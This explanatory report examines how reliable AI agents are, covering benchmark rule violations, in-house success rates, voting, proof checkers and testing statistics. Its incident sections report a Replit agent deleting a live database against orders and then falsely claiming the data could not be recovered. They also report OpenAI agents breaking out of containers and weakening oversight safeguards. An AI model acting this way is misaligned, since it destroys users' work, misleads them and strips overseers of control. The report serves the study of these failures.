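### Broken rules

On τ-bench, the group checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks, or let customers persuade them to break the airline's policy. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of attempts, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.5 and about 5% for GPT-5.2. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

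This is the clearest improvement in the study, but a 6% violation rate is still high for an agent that nobody checks. At that rate, an airline handling 1,000 such requests a day would have about 60 violations daily, though ordinary requests may be easier than the test's. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6 on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1, so at least one must have been high-severity.

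GPT-4o made these judgements, and it is older than most of the models it judged. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, pointed out that nobody had established how reliably one AI model can judge the harm done by another.

### How far the finding holds

Whether reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how one compares the two. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89. Reliability had less room to rise because Claude 3 Haiku started with a high score, since it failed consistently and had little accuracy to lose when conditions changed. The gap is much narrower when measured by how far each figure falls short of perfection, with failures falling by about 74% and the shortfall in reliability by about 63%.

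The GAIA results support the group's claim better. GPT-5.5's reliability there is 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the least accurate model. Its reliability is therefore only about a third closer to a perfect score, while its failure rate is less than half that model's.

The overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of quite different properties, so a score of 0.89 does not mean that an agent works 89% of the time. One agent answers only 25.7% of GAIA questions correctly but has a reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answers 76.2% correctly. The PREreview reviewer asked whether some of the twelve measures rise and fall together, in which case the average would count the same property twice. Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that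 they can't measure this for agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or what conditions an agent should expect.

Two tests are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and 26 airline tasks are very few. If each task had three attempts, the difference in outcome consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is a single task. The airline tasks may also be of little further use for assessing newer models. On a related test, τ²-bench, GPT-5.1 still ranked first on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a page comparing services that host AI models.

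When the group audited its software for GAIA, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers or find copies online. It closed these routes before producing the final results. It also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every question involving a certain type of spreadsheet.

For each test, the group used only one scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% on it with the scaffold the group used for GAIA, according to Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and 78% with Anthropic's own coding agent, according to Princeton's *Claude Code* page. These figures measure accuracy, and reliability may not change in the same way, but a company that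 uses a better scaffold can't assume that the study's scores apply to its agent.

Companies have also released newer models since May 2026, but their own descriptions of these models are of limited help in judging whether reliability has caught up. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 handles long tasks with "rigor and consistency" and that users were confidently giving it their hardest coding work. The Princeton group found it no more reliable on GAIA than Opus 4.5, its predecessor in the study. Both claims could be true, since Anthropic was mostly describing software work and comparing the model with Opus 4.6.

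Some evidence on newer models suggests a closer link between consistency and accuracy. FutureSearch tested nine forecasting agents, including some that ran on Anthropic's later Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and ranked them by a consistency measure that did not use the questions' outcomes. This ranking closely matched the accuracy ranking, with a correlation of 0.85. Opus 5 came first on both and Sonnet 5 last. The test compared agents at one time, so it can't show whether consistency has kept pace with accuracy over the years. Opus 5 may also have had an advantage in accuracy because its training data ran closer to the questions' dates than any other agent's.

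## How often agents finish real work without help

The Princeton group tested agents on prepared tasks that could be scored. Ordinary work is less structured, and a person who sees an agent going wrong can step in. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how agents perform in their own researchers' daily work.

### OpenAI's count of unaided successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, looks at how its researchers used coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped them by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose. But of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had involved at least one human intervention. (Fortune (2026) gave those hours as the agents' own working time, which makes the tasks sound longer than they were.)

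A task counted as a success may have been completed with a person's help. If agents succeed on 60 of 100 tasks and a researcher intervenes in 35 of those 60, the success rate is 60%, but the agents finish only 25 tasks alone.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts the tasks that agents completed with no intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

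| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. A single average for "research tasks" would therefore mislead a manager deciding which of these jobs to leave to an agent.

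Some of the remaining 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks succeeded after a person stepped in, and that person may only have wanted to change the goal or speed up the agent. But a researcher may also have checked an unaided success before using it. OpenAI's figures show how often agents can work without steering, but are much weaker evidence of how often their results can safely be used unchecked.

In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which limits how broadly the results can be interpreted, as The Rundown AI points out. If 40 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also be wrong. If it misjudged a tenth of both successes and failures, a true success rate of 13% would appear as about 20%. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the two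 sets of figures can't be combined.

Researchers seem to find the agents valuable anyway. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working in parallel at the busiest moment of an average day. This fits the Princeton group's account of augmentation, in which an agent that usually needs help can still be very valuable to an expert who is there to give it.

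It also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction.

### What researchers chose to delegate

The rate at which agents completed two-to-four-hour tasks without help doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. As people learn which jobs an agent handles well and stop giving it the others, its success rate rises even if the agent stays the same.

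This effect could be large. Agents succeed at 25% of serving-code tasks and 79% of monitoring tasks. If researchers at first assigned only serving code, and later made about four in ten tasks monitoring, the average success rate would rise from 25% to about 46% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September data show that monitoring and technical help both grew notably between January and August, though nothing suggests a shift this extreme.

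The figures can also fall when people delegate harder tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Within the four-to-eight-hour group, researchers may have moved from routine repairs to vaguer problems. If so, the agents improved by more than the figures show.

Newer models clearly do better than older ones on benchmarks, where researchers can give both the same tasks, so some of the rise at OpenAI is probably real. OpenAI could find out how much by giving its March and October agents the same sample of real requests.

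### Work that Claude leads

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents AI's share of this work as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" here means level 4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

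In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did nearly all the work, but the supervising engineer could still stop a bad fix from taking effect.

If the engineer had also corrected Claude once, Anthropic could still count the work as led by Claude, but OpenAI would not count it as an unaided success. If Claude led a kind of work but failed at a fifth of it, Anthropic could still count all of that work as led by Claude. The two percentages also have different denominators. OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the research and development it measured, weighted by the time people would spend on it.

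Anthropic also relied on its own model for the ratings. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. If Claude tends to overstate its own part in the work, the evaluator may too.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam's argument that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice also relies on OpenAI's data. His extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

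Naam attributes the gap to how people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that software can mark as successes or failures, and such tasks are more clear-cut than most real work. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

METR's work gives his explanation some support. METR acknowledges that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, so its benchmark is not a random sample of anyone's work. In November it added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful.

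One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the general capability index he used for his extrapolations may not be the ideal measure. The choice of index affects the exact ratios but, as shown earlier, doesn't close the gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the 33-fold gap, which compares two figures for the same OpenAI model, but it could mean the best agents do better in real work than Naam's figures suggest. Anthropic has published too little to settle that. METR studied the company from the inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam wants Anthropic to publish as much as OpenAI does.

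The third objection, that some delegated tasks were impossible, could matter more. A researcher might ask an agent to make a program twice as fast when that isn't possible, or to fix a system it can't access. METR can remove broken tasks from its benchmark, but people will still give agents such tasks in real work.

Impossible tasks shorten horizons most when the required success rate is high. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

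OpenAI's November figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's log-logistic curve to the two success rates for each month, with the groups placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. It also shows the results if a fifth or a third of the tasks were impossible regardless of length.

| Share of tasks that were impossible | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
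|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 minutes |
| One fifth | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 19 to 44 minutes |
| One third | 96 minutes to 6.2 hours | 28 to 95 minutes |

The first row supports Naam. The 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes he gives for OpenAI and hardly grew in seven months, although the 50% horizon more than doubled. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, both would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

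Assuming a third of the tasks were impossible, however, the 50% horizon grew almost fourfold and the 80% horizon more than threefold, close to METR's trend. Much of the apparent stagnation at 80% could therefore be due to impossible tasks rather than the agents. The horizons would still be shorter than METR's, which are up to 27 hours at 50% and perhaps 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%. A third is also a high share of impossible requests for experienced researchers to make. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

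Part of the remaining gap could exist because the two measures may time different people. METR bases its task lengths on people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers when METR tested this on its own code. OpenAI's September report describes its groups only by the time "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the code, 16 minutes at OpenAI could equal 80 minutes to almost five hours on METR's scale, which would remove most or all of the gap.

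OpenAI's data show that a manager can't assume agents will finish office tasks as long as the horizons on METR's chart, but they can't show that agents are 33 times less capable in practice than on benchmarks. Impossible requests also make unsupervised work harder, since an agent working alone has to recognise them and report back instead of delivering something that only looks finished.

### Agents that caused damage

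In averages like OpenAI's, a failure that does no harm counts the same as one that destroys something. The best-known destructive failure happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives.

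The agent had permission to run commands on the live data, and Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation, which the software did not enforce. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the database back. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The same mistake could then happen on a test copy, where it would do little harm.

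The loss of 22 tables from a personal project in July 2026, described at the start, was similar. The agent had access to the live database and didn't need confirmation to act, and the developer could repair most of the damage. In both cases, restricting the agent's access would have prevented the loss, however often the agent made mistakes.

At OpenAI, agents got past restrictions that were already in place. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran containers for training. A container is a closed-off environment where a program can run without affecting the rest of the system. The agents were allowed to work inside the containers, but the barriers weren't strong enough to keep them there. OpenAI restored the service with significant additional restrictions and expanded its monitoring. It also paused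 reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

A count of finished tasks could miss a failure like this, because an agent might compromise a system while completing its assignment. Monitoring can also fail. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

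### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

These cases show that such failures can happen and which protections were missing, but not how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the runs that went well. Suppose people report ten deleted databases in a month. If agents worked on databases 10,000 times that month, the failure rate is one in 1,000. If they worked on them 10 million times, it is one in a million, which might be better than people manage. The number of failures is also uncertain, because companies may not disclose embarrassing losses, while dramatic ones attract attention.

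For the same reason, a growing number of incidents doesn't show that agents are becoming less reliable. The Rundown AI reports an elevenfold increase in how long agents ran per OpenAI researcher. If the failure rate per hour had stayed the same, failures per researcher would have risen elevenfold too. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it cited at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. Those incidents may be legally serious however many tests were run, but the failure rate can't be calculated without that number.

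The one figure Anthropic has published with a denominator comes from its live monitoring system, which checks agents' actions before they take effect. According to IT之家, the system covered more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. This isn't a failure rate either, because the system may have blocked some harmless actions and missed some harmful ones. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. To estimate how often its agents do harm, Anthropic would also need people to check a random sample of the work that neither system flagged.

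## Getting dependable results from error-prone agents

A system can be more reliable than the model inside it, which is the strongest reply to the argument that reliability will limit agents. Anthropic's monitoring system, for example, can stop a harmful action without any improvement in the model that attempted it. Computers already depend on this principle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that computers lose and flip single bits all the time, but error correction lets programmers treat them as if they never failed.

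### Voting

The simplest method is to give several agents the same task and use the answer that most of them give. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 97.2% of the time. With five agents, the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1952 and published in 1956, applied this idea to machines with unreliable parts. One part takes in three signals and passes on the majority value, but that part can fail too. If it fails 1% of the time and each signal is wrong 10% of the time, the result is wrong 3.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the part never failed. If it fails at least one time in six, the result is less reliable than a single signal.

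Agents' votes can be hard to count. Software can easily compare three refund amounts, but three agents asked to repair a database will probably write three different commands, and a person or another model then has to judge which commands do the same thing. The agents also can only propose actions until the vote is over, and running three agents costs about three times as much as running one.

### Mistakes that agents share

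The 97.2% figure assumes that the agents make errors independently. Suppose the three agents are still 90% accurate, but on 5% of tasks they all fail together. No vote can then be right more than 95% of the time. If their other errors are independent, three agents reach about 94.2%, so adding more would gain less than one percentage point.

Software engineers tackled this problem in 1978 with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished programs vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions written from one specification by programmers at two universities. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version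 software experiment* (1990) that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. According to Butler and Finelli in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, experiments can't establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical software needs.

Cost was the other obstacle, and AI has largely removed it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions again because language models can write programs cheaply. But language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random.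 More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Their average accuracy was 92%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of questions, where the judges averaged 71%, voting lowered accuracy to 68%.

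The study measures the loss with a standard formula. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, ρ was 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4. Adding weaker models makes the errors more varied, but the weaker models are also wrong more often. A panel of six strong and five weaker judges was worth 3.8 independent ones, yet its majority was right only 91.5% of the time.

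Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, examined 67 models' answers to 330 maths problems and found 17 problems that no model solved. This put a ceiling of 94.8% on the accuracy of any vote among those models. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Newer models may solve some of these problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model fail. A company can't learn the ceiling by comparing models two at a time. Chen's estimate from pairs put shared failures at 2.3%, less than half the rate observed.

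A majority vote can pick a wrong answer even when at least one model has the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

### Retrying with a checker

A checker can find a correct answer even when most attempts are wrong. The agent repeats a task until the checker accepts a result or the attempts run out. If the agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, a perfect checker will find a correct answer within ten attempts 99.9% of the time.

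Now suppose the checker also accepts 10% of wrong answers. Out of 100 attempts, 50 are right and pass, and five of the 50 wrong ones pass too. About 9% of accepted results are therefore wrong, whether the company allows two attempts or two hundred. More attempts make it likelier that the agent delivers something, but don't make what it delivers any more likely to be right. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

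(1 − *p*)*f*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

To bring this down to 1% for the same agent, *f* has to fall to about 1%. Rejecting some correct answers does less harm, because it mostly means the agent has to make more attempts.

This assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task, but GPT-5 always succeeded on some of METR's tasks and always failed on others. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, and the checker again accepts 10% of wrong answers. With one attempt per task, about 9% of accepted results are wrong, as before. With ten attempts, the checker accepts a wrong answer on 65% of the tasks the agent can't do, and 39% of accepted results are wrong.

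Retrying can therefore make an imperfect checker's approval much less trustworthy, especially if some of the agent's tasks are impossible. A company can protect itself by limiting attempts and by trusting a result that passed on the ninth attempt less than one that passed on the first.

### Splitting work into tiny steps

Meyerson and colleagues built a system, MAKER, that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves has almost no chance of finishing without an error.

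MAKER treats each move as a separate task. An agent receives a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system collects answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that models tend to produce them when their reasoning has gone wrong.

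If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative (the worst case), the system chooses the right move with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting every move right, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The system made every move correctly, using more than three million answers from the model.

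The errors were independent enough for voting to work. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong in both. A few moves in the full run were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding malformed answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to make a plan. Each position had one correct next move, which made votes easy to compare, and a short description of the disks gave the agent all the information it needed. The steps were so similar that the researchers could estimate the error rate in advance from a sample. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test models' ability to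 carry out a plan separately from their ability to make one.

Most office work suits this method less well. To correct a customer's bill, an agent first has to work out what went wrong, and if its diagnosis is wrong, a system like MAKER will reliably carry out the wrong correction. Using larger steps doesn't avoid the problem, because two correct answers to a larger step often differ in detail, which makes them harder to vote on. In the researchers' model, the cost of voting also rises exponentially with the size of the step. They report promising early results from letting agents split up the work themselves, but they tested this on multiplying large numbers, where the right answer is also unambiguous.

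### Mathematics checked by computer

In mathematics, a program can do most of a reviewer's work. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step against the rules of logic. Writing proofs in such detail used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI made writing them practical on a large scale. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

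With a checker this strict, an agent can fail most of the time and still be useful. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The model therefore produced results for roughly one problem in eleven, but its failures wasted little more than computing time.

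Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the checker helps, since there was only one error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. But it does show how one unchecked error can spread to work that builds on it.

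Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless version in Lean uses a number type that includes zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

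Lean code can also cover less than a reader assumes. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but a company that treated having Lean code as a pass would have accepted all 290.

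Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes 43.1 million lines in Lean. According to the Xena blog, a person would need to read only the definitions, about 5,600 lines, to be sure of the statement. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. Lean's checking was stricter than human review had been. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe finding a problem in a published argument and avoiding it by taking another route.

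A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Acceptance by Lean, the proof checker, still establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't show that the written argument is sound. An agent trying to get code past the checker doesn't need to follow the written argument if another one works.

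### Errors in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Developers had already fixed the nanoda bug, and they had a fix for Lean's within an hour of the report.

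Using several checkers is a form of N-version programming and has the same weakness. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Independence also offers less protection against an AI system that searches for weaknesses than against accidents. Two checkers may rarely fail on the same ordinary proof, but the system can search for a proof that gets past both. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that he had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

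Lean's developers responded by proving that a checker was correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also by de Moura, describes the checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that the checking method is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so Lean also includes a version in another programming language. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

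### Rewriting code against tests

Few other fields have a checker like Lean, but large rewrites of existing software have something fairly close. When an agent translates a program into another language, it can use the old program's tests to check whether the new version behaves the same way, and keep trying until every test passes.

Unlike a proof, which covers every case, tests cover only a sample. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random test inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. If the agent can edit the tests, it can also make them pass without fixing the code. In the formula for retries, *f* is close to zero for a well-checked Lean proof but usually unknown for a set of tests.

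A rewrite is still easier to check than new code, because the old program gives an expected answer for any input. The company can run both versions on as many inputs as it likes and look at every difference. This takes computing time, and requiring the answers to match carries the old program's bugs into the new one. The comparison also misses anything it doesn't record, such as whether the new version fails under heavy traffic.

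### Limiting the damage

Where no good checker exists, a company can make each failure cheaper, which by the break-even rule raises the error rate it can tolerate.

The most useful protection is often a way to undo the action. Software can save a copy of a database before an agent changes it, and someone can restore the copy if the change is wrong. Copies take storage, and restoring one discards any good work done since. Someone has to notice the mistake while the copy still exists, and the copy must be out of the agent's reach, unlike the backups at PocketOS. A company can't take back an email or payment once it has gone through, but it can hold each one for an hour before sending it, which slows service.

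A sandbox, such as a container, lets an agent fail without affecting anything outside. The Xena post describes putting Anthropic's 13 million lines of code in one before trying to run them, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Lean's new checking command uses a sandbox unless the user turns it off. However, useful work eventually has to leave the sandbox, and someone or something must check it then. An agent may also need data or services that the sandbox blocks, and each opening weakens the barrier. Agents can also break through it, as they did at OpenAI.

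Spending caps limit losses whatever the error rate. If an agent can refund at most $50 per customer and $1,000 a day, the company can lose at most $1,000 a day to mistaken refunds. But if each of 1,000 copies has its own $1,000 limit, a shared flaw could cost $1 million in a day, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Caps delay some legitimate refunds. A customer owed $80 has to wait for a person's approval, and on a busy day the agent may reach its daily limit by noon.

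Narrow permissions prevent some failures. An agent that can read the live database but not change it can't delete a table, however badly it misunderstands its task. But someone has to work out in advance what access each task needs, and will sometimes get it wrong. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops or keeps asking for more, which brings back confirmation fatigue. Giving the agent a few specific tools, such as one that changes a customer's address, is usually better than giving it general access and asking for approval before every command.

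### Handing doubtful tasks to people

A company can also let the agent do the tasks it is confident about and give the rest to people. How well this works depends on discrimination, the measure of how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 100 tasks wrong and hands over the 20 it is least confident about:

| Discrimination | Failures among the 20 tasks handed over | Error rate on the other 80 |
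|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 2 | 10% |
| 0.75 | About 5 | About 6% |
| 1 (perfect) | 10 | 0% |

The middle row assumes that confidence follows a bell curve for both successes and failures. GPT-5.5 scored close to 0.75 in the Princeton study. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored near 0.5, so a company that used its confidence to decide which work to give to people would pay them to do a fifth of the work and gain no reliability on the rest.

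Disagreement between agents is another possible signal. If three independent agents are each 90% accurate and a person takes every task on which they don't all agree, people do about 27% of the work and almost none of the remaining answers are wrong. But if the agents give the same wrong answer on 5% of tasks, as in the earlier example, people do about 14% of the work and 5.8% of the answers the agents agree on are still wrong. That is no better than the error rate of a majority vote, because shared mistakes never produce a disagreement.

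Handing over doubtful tasks gives the reviewer more reason to stay alert, because failures are more common among them. In the middle row of the table, a quarter of the tasks that reach a person contain a failure, compared with a tenth of all tasks. But if the agent gets stuck at two in the morning, the company must either pay someone to be on call or let the work wait until the office opens.

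## How much testing shows that a system can act alone

Voting, checkers and narrow permissions can make an agent's work more reliable, but a company needs to know how often the work still goes wrong before it stops reviewing it. Measuring the failure rate takes more trials when failures are rarer.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests in a test without a mistake. Even an agent that fails on 1% of requests would have a 37% chance of doing this, while one that fails on 3% would have only about a 5% chance. The test therefore rules out failure rates above 3% with 95% confidence.

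An agent that fails with probability *f* gets through *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *f*, at 95% confidence, of about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, 99.9% takes about 3,000, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. Five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%.

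A single failure in *n* runs raises the limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the agent needs about 4,700 runs to support a claim of 99.9%. To have a good chance of passing without a failure, an agent has to be considerably more reliable than the claim. An agent that is exactly 99.9% reliable has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, while one that is 99.99% reliable has a 74% chance.

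The runs also have to be independent. Running 30 tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but agents often succeed or fail at the same task every time, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. If the agent succeeds every time, the company has learned a lot about those 30 tasks, but the agent could still be unable to do about 10% of the other tasks it will meet.

Someone also has to notice the failures. If a checker catches only 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(0.8*n*), and a claim of 99.9% reliability requires 3,750 clean runs. If the checker caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the claim would require about 22,000. Checking 3,000 results at five minutes each takes a person 250 hours, and checking 300,000 takes more than 12 years of full-time work.

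### Limits on testing software

Testing whether a system meets the failure rates that aircraft designers aim for takes impossibly long. In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

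Even when a program improves steadily as developers fix its bugs, the remaining bugs can take too long to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

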